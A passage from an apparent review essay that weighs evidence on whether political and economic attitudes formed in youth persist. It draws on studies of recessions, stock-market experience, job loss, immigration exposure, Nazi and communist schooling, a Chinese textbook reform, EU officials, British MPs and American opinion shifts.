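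They reported that people who had lived through a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 were more likely to think that success depends on luck rather than hard work, to want the government to do more for the poor, and to vote Democratic. The effect on support for redistribution was tiny. Support rose by .014 standard deviations for each standard deviation of exposure to recession, which implies a gap of about .03 standard deviations between people who had lived through a recession and people who had not. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the recession group would favour redistribution more only about 51 per cent of the time. The effect on party and voting was larger.

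The comparison with other ages matters most for the impressionable years hypothesis. Giuliano and Spilimbergo repeated the analysis for recessions in six other eight-year periods, from ages 2–9 to 50–57, and found little or no effect before 17 or after 25. Recessions at 26 to 33 seemed to affect political behaviour, but this effect disappeared once they controlled for recessions at 18 to 25. Even without a coding error, the comparison would have favoured youth somewhat, because the survey gives the region where people lived at 16, and they are more likely to have moved elsewhere as they get older. Assigning them the wrong region's recessions would make later recessions seem to have less effect. Giuliano and Spilimbergo got similar results when they included only people who still lived in the same region.

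It is unclear how much of this holds up. *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics*, reran the analysis on the American data and on the World Values Survey. It reproduced the results for questions that directly measure support for redistribution, but not clearly for other outcomes, and a third set of surveys from many countries showed the same pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the retraction notice, which exempts none of the results. A small effect on support for redistribution therefore seems plausible, but there is much less evidence for the claims about voting, and probably for those about luck. A small effect from recessions at age 20 would also not rule out an effect at age 40.

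Bietenbeck, Sunde and Thiemann (2025), in *Recession experiences during early adulthood shape prosocial attitudes later in life*, studied prosociality, the inclination to benefit others, in about 64,000 people from 74 countries. Those who had lived through a recession in early adulthood were less prosocial later, and recessions at other ages showed no such link. If both this and the result on redistribution are right, people who want more redistribution after an early recession may want it because they expect to need help themselves, and probably not out of generosity.

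### Depression babies and the weight of recent years

Americans who lived through the Depression of the 1930s have a reputation for avoiding the stock market ever after. Malmendier and Nagel, in *Depression Babies* (2011), tested whether this holds for good and bad markets in general. They used the Survey of Consumer Finances, a long-running American survey of household wealth, with data from 1960 to 2007. For every household they calculated a weighted average of the stock returns in each year since the head of the household was born. The weight depends on how long ago the year was:

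weight of the year *k* years ago ∝ (age − *k*)^λ

The expression in brackets is the person's age at the time. If λ is 0, every year of life counts equally, as in the running tally that might explain the response to Watergate. If λ is negative, early years count for more than recent ones, and if it is positive, recent years count for more. Malmendier and Nagel did not choose λ in advance but estimated the value that best fitted people's investments. For a 50-year-old, different values have these consequences:

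| λ | Weight of last year, compared with the year at age 20 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 times |
| 0 | the same |
| 1 | 2.45 times |
| 1.5 | 3.8 times |

With λ at 1.5, for example, last year gets 49^1.5, or 343, and the year at age 20 gets 20^1.5, or about 89.

The estimates were positive and similar for all four measures of risk-taking, which included owning stocks, owning bonds and saying one is willing to take financial risks. Malmendier and Nagel's weights for the crash of 2008 correspond to a λ of about 1. The crash has a weight of 6.7 per cent in the experience of someone aged 30 in 2009, which matches the formula with λ at 1, since 29 ÷ (1 + 2 + … + 29) is .067. That weight falls to 3.8 per cent when the person is 40 and to 1.7 per cent at 60.

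Young people still react more strongly to a crash, as they would under the running tally. Malmendier and Nagel estimated that the 2008 crash would lower stock ownership by about 6 percentage points among 30-year-olds, from about 20 per cent, and by about 3 points among 60-year-olds. Someone who looked only at the months after the crash could mistake this difference for evidence of the impressionable years.

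With λ at 1, the crash makes up about 1.6 per cent of a 60-year-old's experience if they met it at 29, and 2.8 per cent if they met it at 49. The impressionable years hypothesis predicts the reverse. Early experience does last in this model, but later experience counts for more. Ghitza and colleagues' weights for political events, by contrast, peak between the ages of 14 and 24.

The formula has a single exponent, though, so its weights can only rise steadily or fall steadily with age. They cannot peak at 20, dip, and then climb again towards the present. The estimates show that recent years outweigh distant ones overall, but they could miss a modest extra weight on early adulthood.

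Ampudia and Ehrmann (2015) found in *Macroeconomic Experiences and Risk Taking of Euro Area Households* that past stock returns also affect how much risk households take in the euro area. Distant years had somewhat less influence than in the American results, but the effect was still substantial. Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020) object to theories in which investors overweight only the last year or two, because economic shocks seem to alter investment and spending for decades.

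It is less clear that any of this concerns values. People who had lived through low returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, according to the published abstract of *Depression Babies*, so they may avoid stocks because they expect to lose money rather than because they have come to dislike risk. Malmendier and Nagel did not try to separate these explanations. Stock returns affected only investment in stocks, and bond returns only investment in bonds, which looks more like a forecast about a particular market than a change of character. New returns also correct forecasts every year. Nothing comparable happens to a belief that the poor deserve help, which may be one reason recent experience outweighs earlier experience in finance.

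Brain research does not settle which pattern to expect. Giuliano and Spilimbergo cite the loss of many brain connections during adolescence as a reason to expect a special period in youth. Malmendier (2021), in *Experience Effects in Finance*, stresses that connections keep forming and weakening throughout life. She notes that even American central bankers tilt their inflation forecasts towards the inflation they have lived through, but concedes that drawing conclusions about beliefs from molecules is a daring step.

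### Losing a job early or late

In a regional recession, some people lose their jobs and others only read about it. People who become unemployed have more similar experiences, and a panel study can record their opinions before and after they lose work. *Unemployment and Redistributive Attitudes during and after the Impressionable Years* (2025), a preprint, makes this comparison using the LISS panel, which followed people in the Netherlands from 2008 to 2025. Unemployment raised support for redistribution in early adulthood but not later in life.

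The Dutch study used fixed effects with individual slopes, which allow each person their own trend and measure only departures from it. Suppose, for example, a woman's support for redistribution rises by 0.1 points a year for ten years, for reasons unrelated to work, and she loses her job halfway through. Her average is then 0.5 points higher in the five years after the loss than in the five years before. A standard fixed-effects analysis, which compares people with their own average, would wrongly attribute some of that rise to unemployment, while the Dutch study's method would find no effect.

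The analysis also controls for people's risk of unemployment, including how it changes over time. A worker in an unstable industry may favour generous benefits before ever losing a job, and young workers may hold less secure jobs. Changes in that risk did not explain the results, except possibly in the oldest age group. According to the preprint, this exception suggests that the influence of the impressionable years may weaken towards the end of a career.

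Of the economic studies, this one comes closest to measuring susceptibility, because people of different ages experienced the same kind of event. It could also help explain why Keskintürk found that life events such as unemployment barely changed political opinions on average, since an effect confined to the young would look smaller when averaged over all ages. But job loss at 22 differs somewhat from job loss at 50, because the younger person may have fewer savings and is more likely to be losing a job for the first time. The study also doesn't show that the stronger reaction in youth lasts, which would take a follow-up longer than 17 years to establish.

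### Immigrants in the county at 18

In *Impressions for a Lifetime*, Mazza, Mendola and Scipioni (2026) studied exposure to immigration in youth. They used a large German household panel with full records of where people had lived, and matched 5,127 people who turned 18 between 1995 and 2018 with the share of immigrants in their county at that age. The share averaged 8 per cent and ranged from under 1 to almost 30 per cent. Between 1999 and 2022, each person was asked about five times whether they were worried about immigration. About 65 per cent of the answers were "very" or "somewhat" worried.

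In a simple comparison, people whose county had more immigrants when they were 18 were less likely to be worried later, by about half a percentage point for each extra percentage point of immigrants. But cities such as Berlin and Frankfurt differ from rural Thuringia in many other ways, so Mazza and colleagues compared people from the same county who turned 18 in different years, adjusting for differences between birth cohorts and between survey years. The relationship then reversed, and each extra percentage point of immigrants at 18 raised the chance of being worried by 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7.

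The immigrant share in the county where people lived at 30 had no detectable effect (an estimate of −0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.8). Mazza and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to the formative period. The evidence for this is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because one estimate can be significant and another not without the two being reliably different. The estimates for exposure at 18 and at 30 differ by 1.9 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 if the estimates are independent. A difference at least that large would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if exposure had the same effect at both ages.

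Eighteen was also a practical choice, since the county figures begin in 1995 and an earlier age would have excluded one of the study's largest cohorts. Most people still live at home at 18, and many will have spent their childhood in the same county. The study therefore can't separate the effect of living in a county at 18 from the effect of living there at 12.

The follow-up is short for a study of lifelong impressions. Respondents were 22 to 45 when they answered, with an average age of 27, so most answers came within about a decade of the exposure. Immigrant shares were fairly stable until around 2010 and then rose in most counties. Anyone who turned 18 during that rise was at most 30 in the last survey, so much of the useful variation probably comes from people who were still in or near their impressionable years.

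The effect was also stronger among people who had grown up in larger towns and cities. For them, an extra percentage point of immigrants raised worry by 1.9 points, compared with about 0.6 for people from places of up to 50,000 inhabitants. Mazza and colleagues suggest that people in smaller places get to know immigrants personally, which would reduce the sense of threat, but they did not measure contact, so this is a guess. A rise in the number of immigrants doesn't by itself show what teenagers experienced, which could have been new classmates or alarming headlines.

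### Lasting attitudes or lasting circumstances

A recession affects young people's careers as well as their impression of how the economy works. Giuliano and Spilimbergo cite research by Kahn and by Oreopoulos and colleagues showing that economic shocks can damage people's position in the labour market for a long time. Columbia Business School also reports that recessions experienced between 18 and 25 have lasting effects on incomes and careers. A man who started work in a slump may favour redistribution at 45 because he is still poorer than he would otherwise have been. His opinion would then reflect his current circumstances, and it could change within a year if he came into money. Such an attitude is stable without being resistant to change, like the views of Bennington graduates who had surrounded themselves with liberal friends.

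Giuliano and Spilimbergo tried to rule this out by controlling for income, education, marriage and employment at the time of the interview, and in some analyses for the family's income when the respondent was 16. Apart from the retraction, a weakness of these controls is that people matched on current income may be less alike in other ways. Someone who started work in a slump and earns an average income at 45 has probably had to raise their pay more than someone who started in a boom and earns the same, and may be more ambitious or have had more help. Income in one year also misses debts, savings and years of insecure work.

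Malmendier and Nagel also controlled for wealth and income, but they have a stronger argument that wealth is not the whole explanation. High returns on either stocks or bonds make investors richer, yet good years for bonds did not encourage people to buy stocks. Malmendier still acknowledges that it is often hard to control for everything a shock changes in people's lives.

The Dutch study provides stronger evidence because it compares the same people over time. Losing a job lowers income at 50 as well as at 22, so if a lower income were enough to make people favour redistribution, older workers who lost their jobs should have changed their views too. Low income could still explain the age difference if job loss hits young people harder.

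Mazza and colleagues accounted for fewer personal circumstances, adjusting for education but not income in their main analysis. They did control for the share of immigrants where respondents lived at the time of the interview, and the effect of the share at 18 remained. When they also added local unemployment at 18, the estimate stayed at about 1.7 points, but its standard error grew to 1.0, so it was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. Higher local unemployment at 18 was itself linked to more worry about immigration. *Birthplaces That Don't Matter*, a preprint based on the same German panel, argues that growing up amid economic insecurity makes people more receptive to the idea that immigrants are a threat.

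A better test would follow people who started work in a recession but whose earnings later caught up. If they still favoured redistribution as strongly as people whose earnings never did, their current income could not explain that support.

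## Schooling and propaganda under dictatorships

Several dictatorships have deliberately tried to give a whole generation a particular set of values, mainly through schools and youth organisations. If the regime later collapses, researchers can see whether the values outlast the institutions that taught them. But these states taught young people far more than they taught anyone else. If the young kept more of those values, it may be because they were more impressionable or just because they were taught more.

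### Germans born in the 1930s

Under the Nazis, from 1933 to 1945, racial ideology ran through the whole school curriculum. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook spent 45 of its 105 pages on race. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for the effects half a century later. It used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 that included seven questions about Jews, and kept about 5,300 respondents whose parents and grandparents were German.

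Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed antisemites if they strongly agreed with three statements: that Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims. About 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, more than twice the share among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s. After adjusting for education, sex and other characteristics, they estimated that the share in the 1930s cohort was 5.8 percentage points higher than the 3.6 per cent among everyone else. The cohort's average score across all seven questions was 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale, or about 0.3 standard deviations.

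Some of this gap exists because people born long after the war are generally less antisemitic. Compared only with others born before 1950, the 1930s cohort was 3.9 percentage points higher on committed antisemitism and 0.2 points higher on the average of the seven questions. Most of the cohort did not become extremists.

Ageing is an unlikely explanation, because a steady effect of age cannot produce a peak among people born in a single decade. But these people also went through bombing, defeat and hunger as children, and the surveys can't separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of schooling.

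The ages fit the traditional impressionable years, 17 to 25, badly. People born in the 1930s were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, so none of them had turned 17 under the Nazis. Only people born between about 1916 and 1920 spent all the years from 17 to 25 under Nazi rule, and the 1910s cohort did not stand out in the same way. But few of them were still alive in 1996, and the war had killed many of the men.

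War deaths probably distort the figures for the 1920s cohort too. People born in that decade held more antisemitic views on average than other people did. The women among them were also more likely to be committed antisemites, but the men were not. Voigtländer and Voth argue that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties. As evidence, they show that fewer men born in the 1920s survived into the sample in places with a record of antisemitic violence and denunciation. Even allowing for these deaths, the study is better evidence for an influence at school age (Bartels and Jackman's range is 7 to 17) than for one in the early twenties.

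### What the region already believed

Antisemitic parties stood in German elections long before the Nazis. Voigtländer and Voth matched each respondent's town with these parties' average share of the vote there between 1890 and 1912. Committed antisemites made up nearly 8 per cent of respondents in the third of places where the parties had done best, compared with a little over 2 per cent in the third where they had done worst.

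This link with old votes was much stronger among people born in the 1930s. The published coefficients imply that where the parties had won no votes (or had not stood), the share of committed antisemites was 4.3 percentage points higher in this cohort than among other people. Where the parties had won 10 per cent, it was about 8.3 points higher. Nazi schooling apparently had some effect where there was no local support, and roughly twice as much where support was moderate.

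Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs. On that view, pupils in antisemitic districts absorbed more of what they were taught. But they could also have absorbed the same amount as other pupils and lost less of it after 1945, because the people around them agreed with it. A survey taken in 1996 can't distinguish between these explanations, though the difference matters for how long values last.

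Families also mattered. Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth as a boy, later wrote that children like him never had a chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), an earlier working paper by the same two economists, found evidence that parents pass antisemitic attitudes to their children. In towns where the 1930s cohort contained unusually many extremists, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more antisemitic than the old voting record alone would predict.

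Radio subscriptions, cinema seats and Nazi party membership also varied from town to town, but none predicted how much more antisemitic the 1930s cohort was than other people. Voigtländer and Voth conclude by elimination that schools and youth organisations were probably the main cause. Every German child went through the same schools, so there is no untaught group of the same age to compare.

### East and West Germans after reunification

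The division of Germany provided a better comparison group. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist regime that intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed a great deal of income, while West Germans of the same age lived under capitalism. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, treated this as a natural experiment because people had not chosen their side of the border. In 1997 and 2002, people in both halves of the country answered household panel questions about what part the government should play in providing financial security.

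East Germans wanted the state to do more than West Germans did, even after the two economists controlled for economic incentives. They needed that control because East Germans were poorer, and poorer people have more to gain from redistribution. Emigration is harder to control for. Several million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked a powerful state had the most reason to go. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the people who stayed already favored a larger role for the state.

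Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reported in the working-paper version that the gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. This fits poorly with the impressionable years hypothesis. An East German born in 1930 was 15 when communist rule began and 60 when it ended, while one born in 1965 spent their whole childhood and youth under it. If only early experience mattered, the younger person should be at least as attached to state provision as the older one.

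The hypothesis could still fit these results. The first survey came seven years after reunification, and younger East Germans may have started out just as attached to the state as older ones, then adapted faster to the new system. That would mean people become harder to change with age, but the increasing persistence hypothesis predicts this equally well. Without a comparable survey from 1990, nobody can say whether the age difference arose before or after reunification.

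It is also unclear how much of the gap came from teaching. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a digest by the National Bureau of Economic Research, quotes the economists as saying that East Germans may have learned the virtues of communism at school or may have grown used to a large public sector. People can grow used to a large public sector without being taught to favor it, and they can do so as adults.

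Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that East and West Germany would converge completely in one to two generations. They had only two surveys, so they could measure the average speed of convergence but not whether it was changing. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) added a later survey and found that East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed. This slowdown greatly affects any forecast. For example, a hypothetical 10-point gap that falls to 8 in five years would close after another 20 years if it kept losing 2 points every five years. If it instead lost a fifth of its size every five years, about 3 points would remain after those 20 years, and it would never fully close.

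The follow-up also covered people born after reunification, who never attended East German schools, and concluded that parents had passed on their preferences to a significant extent. Some of the apparent persistence of early lessons may therefore come from the continuing influence of families and neighbourhoods, much as like-minded friends may have sustained the views of Bennington's graduates.

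### A new politics textbook in China

Cohorts that had different textbooks usually also had different childhoods, a problem the economist Noam Yuchtman describes in his 2023 slides. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, largely avoids this problem by using a reform that reached different Chinese provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010.

The reform changed the textbooks for the last three years of high school. In politics, almost every province replaced the same old version with the same new one. Officials were open about wanting to shape students' views. *Curriculum and ideology*, a VoxEU column by the researchers, reports that one of the new book's writers called the work an act of the state and not an individual's academic activity.

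Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and used a difference-in-differences design. They compared how views changed between successive school classes in provinces that switched textbooks, and subtracted the change between the same classes in provinces that had not yet switched. Keskintürk's comparison of new parents with childless people uses the same approach. This works if views in the provinces would have changed alike without the reform.

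Students who had used the new books viewed how China is governed more favourably, held different views on democracy, and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on whether they also behaved differently was mixed. All of them attended the same university when they answered, so their current surroundings are unlikely to explain the differences.

This is the cleanest evidence in the group that the content of schooling changes political attitudes. It doesn't show whether age matters, because no forty-year-olds studied the new textbook. It is also little evidence of persistence, because the students answered within a few years of leaving school, under the same government that had commissioned the textbook, and had recently studied the approved answers for an exam. A follow-up when they are 45 would be far more informative about persistence.

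### Communism in childhood and in adulthood

Communist states tried to persuade adults as well as schoolchildren, using workplaces and party meetings, so formerly communist countries are the best place to compare exposure at different ages. In *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes*, Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2014) analysed surveys from 14 of these countries, conducted in 1990–92 and 1998–2001. They counted the years each person had lived under communism from the age of 6, and related the total to support for democracy and for capitalism.

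Their method requires exposure to communism to vary separately from age. If communism lasted 45 years in a country, a 55-year-old and a 75-year-old in 1990 had both lived under it for 45 years after the age of 6. Communism also began decades earlier in the Soviet Union than in Poland. On average, longer exposure convinced people rather than repelling them. Thirty extra years were associated with about half a standard deviation less support for democracy and a quarter of a standard deviation less support for capitalism. Comparing only people within the same country and survey year cut the estimate for democracy by about 60 per cent.

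Pop-Eleches and Tucker then split each person's exposure at 18. The within-country estimates, in points on each index, were:

| Change in support for | Each year at ages 6–17 | Each year from 18 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −.007 | .000 |
| Capitalism | −.005 | −.003 |

A year under dictatorship seems to matter more in childhood than in adulthood, especially for views on democracy. For support for capitalism, the two yearly effects were not reliably different. Because adulthood lasts longer, its total effect would be larger, with thirty adult years lowering support by .09 and twelve childhood years lowering it by .06.

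Three years later, the same two political scientists reached the opposite conclusion in *Communism's Shadow* (Pop-Eleches and Tucker, 2017), which drew on a wider range of surveys covering two decades after communism. According to the publisher's summary, the longer people had lived under communism, "especially as adults", the more they supported the beliefs associated with it. The TRT World Research Centre's review of the book also reports that adult exposure mattered more on many dimensions, and adds that this contradicts findings from other parts of the world.

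The answer may be so unstable partly because adult exposure is very hard to separate from age. In 1990, a Pole of 40 had spent 22 adult years under communism and a Pole of 50 had spent 32, so the difference in exposure matched the difference in age. The two can be separated mainly by using data on people who were already adults when communism arrived and people who turned 18 after it ended. A modest change in which countries and years the data cover could therefore shift the result. The book has the broader evidence and deserves more weight, but neither version establishes that childhood exposure has a much stronger effect than adult exposure.

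Gender equality was an exception. In an interview for *Meet the Authors*, published by ZOiS, a Berlin research centre on eastern Europe, the two explained that people who had lived under communism as adolescents were more supportive of gender equality, as official ideology intended. Overall, exposure to communism had no positive effect on support and possibly a negative one, so exposure in adulthood must have reduced it.

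The effect of exposure also varied by religion, much as it did by region in Germany. In the 2014 article, exposure lowered support for democracy about twice as much among Orthodox Christians as among Protestants, and anti-capitalist teaching had little effect on Protestants. Pop-Eleches and Tucker had expected this because Orthodox churches have traditionally accommodated rulers more readily. According to the TRT review of the book, exposure had no effect on market attitudes among Muslims who regularly attended services.

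Within countries, the clearest effect came from years lived between Stalinism and reformist communism, when the party still held its monopoly but had given up mass terror. Years under Stalinism, the harshest period, had only a marginal effect, and years under reformist communism had almost none. Pop-Eleches and Tucker suggest that Stalinism may have converted some people and repelled others, leaving the average almost unchanged. If so, the strong pressure that Sears thought necessary for changing young people can also backfire.

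### Reasoning in three Romanian generations

A small study in the Romanian city of Timișoara tested directly for a sensitive period. In *The effects of sociocultural changes on epistemic thinking across three generations*, Ionescu, Furdui and colleagues (2023) interviewed 147 people from three groups: those born in 1989 or later, those aged 15 to 25 when communism fell in 1989, and those who were then 45 or older. They expected the sudden arrival of open debate to change how people reason about disagreements, with a smaller effect on people who encountered it late in life.

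Participants judged ten disputes, such as whether warm summer days are nicer than cool autumn ones. An absolutist answer holds that one side is simply right. An evaluativist answer allows that both may have a point but that one has the better case. The averages out of ten were:

| Age in 1989 | Absolutist answers | Evaluativist answers |
|---|---|---|
| 45 or older | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 15 to 25 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
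| Not yet born, or born that year | 3.4 | 1.5 |

The two younger groups did not differ reliably from each other, but the oldest differed from both. People who had grown up under communism but were still young when it ended reasoned much like those who never knew it, as the impressionable years hypothesis predicts.

The result is weaker than it looks. Nobody in the study was between 26 and 44 in 1989, so it cannot show when openness declined, or whether it did so suddenly. The oldest participants were also at least 75 at the interview, and the study had no group of that age from a country without such a transition. Ionescu and colleagues found that education accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in absolutist answers, social media use for another 6, and belonging to the oldest group for only 2 more, which was not quite significant. But they entered age group last, and in this kind of regression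 any variation that variables share is attributed to the one entered first. When they added age group, the coefficient for social media went from −.32 to .09. The oldest participants were the ones not on social media, so these data can't separate the effect of age group from that of social media use.

Styles of reasoning are also different from values. The researchers cite a survey comparison of eight Romanian cohorts, which found that most basic social attitudes, except those on religion, differed little between people raised before and after 1989. Another study found no significant differences in values among Romanians aged about 30, 45 and 60. Parents may have passed on their values regardless of what schools taught, or people of all ages may have changed together. Comparisons like these could also fail to detect effects as small as Pop-Eleches and Tucker's within-country estimates.

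### Youth or schooling

Most of these results can be explained without assuming that young people are especially receptive. The Nazi state concentrated on pupils, and its beliefs survived most clearly among them. Germans who were 20 at the time had mostly left school, so they may have been less antisemitic because they were too old to be moulded, or only because they had missed the lessons. The Chinese reform shows that lessons matter even among people of nearly the same age, which makes the second explanation more credible.

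The communist countries provide the strongest evidence against the idea that only the young can absorb such values. Adults there were exposed to official doctrine too, and their attitudes shifted more the longer they were exposed, in East Germany and more widely. But a year of exposure involved much more instruction for pupils, who spent hours a day with teachers, than for adults, who might attend an occasional meeting. Equal effects per year could therefore mean that adults took in more from each hour of instruction. Adults also learned from having a state job, a state flat and fixed prices, which they encountered more often than pupils encountered any textbook lesson. For these reasons, years of exposure are not enough to determine how susceptible each age group was.

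When the regimes fell, new governments replaced the textbooks, but parents, neighbours and congregations remained, and the lessons lasted best where those people had agreed with them. A fair test of whether youth itself makes values last would give pupils and adults the same training, then move both groups into surroundings that no longer rewarded it. No dictatorship ran such a test, though the experience of adults who join a demanding institution and later leave it comes fairly close.

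## Adults under strong influence: officials, ageing cohorts and personality training

Most people who work at international organisations start there after their early twenties. The rules of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, require its officials to put the Union's interest before their own country's. Other adults have faced pressure to change because society stopped approving of opinions they had grown up with. A few have volunteered for training meant to change their personality. The impressionable years hypothesis claims that people resist change after their mid-twenties. If that is right, none of these influences should have much lasting effect.

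### Officials of the European Commission

In *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, Hooghe (2005) asked whether working at the European Commission makes people support European integration. She chose the Commission because such an effect should be easier to find there than almost anywhere else. It has the exclusive right to draft EU legislation and selects its own staff with little interference from governments. Its roughly 24,000 career civil servants are forbidden to take instructions from any government. If even the Commission can't shape its employees' views, weaker international organisations probably can't either.

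Hooghe surveyed the Commission's top permanent officials in 1996 and 2002. Their support for the Commission's principles was fairly high, but she traced it mainly to their national backgrounds, specifically earlier work in a national ministry, loyalty to a national party, and experience of how their own country distributes power. For example, someone from a federal country may find another level of government in Brussels less strange than someone from a centralised country does. Officials also supported integration when it seemed to benefit their country.

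The views that officials brought with them apparently mattered more than their years at the Commission. This seems to support the impressionable years hypothesis, but some of the earlier influences reached people well after 25. An official who moved to Brussels at 45 may have spent twenty years in a ministry at home. If the ministry shaped her views, she was open to influence as an adult, and the Commission may have affected her less only because it had less control over her career.

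Hooghe also distinguishes being young from being new. Newcomers of any age tend to be disoriented and eager to fit in, so their first months in an organisation should change them more than later ones. Bennington's first-year students were both young and new, so nobody can tell which made them easy to influence. A fifty-year-old in her first month at the Commission is new but not young. If she changes as readily as a 25-year-old recruit, young people may seem impressionable mainly because they are so often newcomers.

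However, comparing officials at a single moment is a poor way to detect change. Suppose the recruits of 1980 arrived with an average support for integration of 50 out of 100 and their work raised it to 60, while the recruits of 2000 arrived at 60. A survey in 2002 would find no difference between the two groups, even though the older one had changed. A survey could also suggest change where there was none, because sceptics may resign early and leave behind long-serving officials who were enthusiasts from the start. Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues make the same general objection to most research on the subject in *Do international institutions matter?* (2019).

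Connolly and Kassim (2016), in *‘Supranationalism’ in Question*, also studied the Commission and concluded that both officials' earlier roles and their experience after recruitment shape their beliefs. So although Hooghe's surveys are good evidence that earlier loyalties persist, they only weakly support the claim that senior officials can't change.

### British members of parliament

A panel study avoids the problem of comparing different recruits. *The Endurance of Politicians' Values Over Four Decades* (Searing, Jacoby and Tyner, 2018) compared how the same British members of parliament ranked their political values some forty years apart and found that the values endured.

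This evidence is unusual because it concerns values, while most panels measure attitudes. A politician ranking freedom and equality must decide which matters more when they conflict. Rankings do miss some changes. An MP's ranking would stay the same if they came to care less about everything, or if they still put equality second but now meant equal opportunities by it instead of equal incomes.

MPs also have unusual reasons to be consistent. Parties choose candidates who already share their outlook, and those who win seats spend their working lives defending their principles in public, among colleagues who agree with them. They may have heard plenty of opposing arguments, but many would have lost their friends and their career if they had changed sides. Their surroundings could therefore explain their stability, as may also be true of the Bennington graduates. The study also had no twenty-year-olds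 to compare them with, and the MPs who could answer again after forty years must have been fairly young for MPs at the start.

### Older Americans from 1972 to 2004

Most people, unlike officials, have no public record to defend. In *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (2007), Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler examined how ordinary Americans' attitudes changed over three decades in which the country became more liberal. They used data on 46,510 respondents from 25 rounds of the General Social Survey and compared people aged 60 and over with those aged 18 to 39. The questions covered the position of women and black people, the civil liberties of groups such as atheists, communists and gay people, and private matters such as divorce and the right to die.

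To measure how far people over 60 had changed their minds, the researchers had to separate change within each cohort from replacement, as the oldest died and others turned 60. The principle is easiest to see with an invented example over ten years, in which the figures are the percentage who would let an atheist give a public speech:

| Born | 1974 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| 1885–1894 | 20 (aged 80–89) | no longer in the survey |
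| 1895–1904 | 30 (aged 70–79) | 34 (aged 80–89) |
| 1905–1914 | 40 (aged 60–69) | 44 (aged 70–79) |
| 1915–1924 | 50 (aged 50–59, too young to count) | 54 (aged 60–69) |

If the cohorts are equally large, the average for people over 60 rises from 30 to 44. If nobody had changed their mind, the three cohorts over 60 in 1984 would still have been at 30, 40 and 50, an average of 40. Replacement therefore accounts for 10 of the 14 points, and change within cohorts for the other 4.

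In the survey data, people over 60 had changed within their cohorts, mostly towards greater tolerance. The University of Vermont's *Aging Liberally* reports that people under 40 changed too, but less. Conner's *Old Dogs, New Opinions* (2008) reports that older people became more tolerant of free speech for unpopular groups, while those under 40 became less so. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Granny Goes Left* (2008), older people were nearly three times as likely as younger ones to have stopped attributing black Americans' problems to a lack of motivation or ability and to blame discrimination and poor education instead. The survey interviewed different people each time, so this figure must compare shifts in cohort averages and can't count individuals who changed their minds.

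Older people started out far more conservative than young adults, so more of them had a conservative opinion to give up. If 80 per cent of young adults already hold the liberal view, at most 20 per cent can still adopt it. The larger shift among older people therefore doesn't show that they were more susceptible.

Deaths can also change a cohort's average. Suppose 40 per cent of a cohort are tolerant at 60, and over the next ten years 20 per cent of the tolerant members die, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Tolerant people then make up 45 per cent of the survivors, even though nobody has changed their mind. Something like this is plausible, because better-educated people tend to be more tolerant and to live longer. But it can't explain why older people became more conservative on a few questions. Overall, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that attitudes barely change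 after 25.

### When replacement is too slow

The share of a national opinion shift that comes from cohort replacement varies greatly by issue. Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, attributes about 85 per cent of the change in American opinion on interracial marriage to cohort replacement, which means that little of it came from people changing their minds.

Same-sex marriage is very different. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, reports that support among Americans for same-sex couples' right to marry rose from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016. Generational replacement is too slow to produce such a rise. If one sixtieth of the adult population is replaced each year, about 47 per cent is new after 28 years. Even if every newcomer supported same-sex marriage, and everyone else supported it at the 1988 rate, total support would reach only about 53 per cent. Many people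 who were already adults in 1988 must have changed their minds. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which used answers from 13,483 adults, also attributes the rise mainly to a period effect.

The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* reports that between 2003 and 2013 support rose from 17 to 31 per cent among people born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51 to 70 per cent among those born after 1980. The younger group gained more percentage points, but comparing points is misleading when one group starts near the bottom of the scale and the other in the middle. The odds, or the number of supporters for each opponent or undecided person, partly avoid this problem. They slightly more than doubled in both groups, from 0.20 to 0.45 in the older and from 1.04 to 2.33 in the younger.

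By that measure, people who were about 58 to 75 in 2003 responded as strongly to the changing times as people who had just reached adulthood. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the younger generation interviewed in 2013 were still children in 2003.

### Stable rankings during a national shift

Such averages do not show what individuals do. In *Change and Continuity in Attitudes Toward Homosexuality Across the Lifespan*, Ekstam used the same General Social Survey panels as Kiley and Vaisey to see how well people's answers predicted their answers four years later. The analysis covered 3,765 people aged 18 to 80, who were asked about same-sex marriage and whether sexual relations between adults of the same sex are wrong.

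The answers were very stable. On both questions, the correlation over four years was at least .70, compared with .59 for how liberal or conservative people called themselves. Average support for same-sex marriage still rose by about .07 on a scale from 0 to 1 over those years, because Americans became more supportive as a group while largely keeping their positions relative to one another.

Stability also rose with age. For the question on sexual relations, Ekstam's basic model implies:

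share of a gap that remains after four years = .576 + .003 × age

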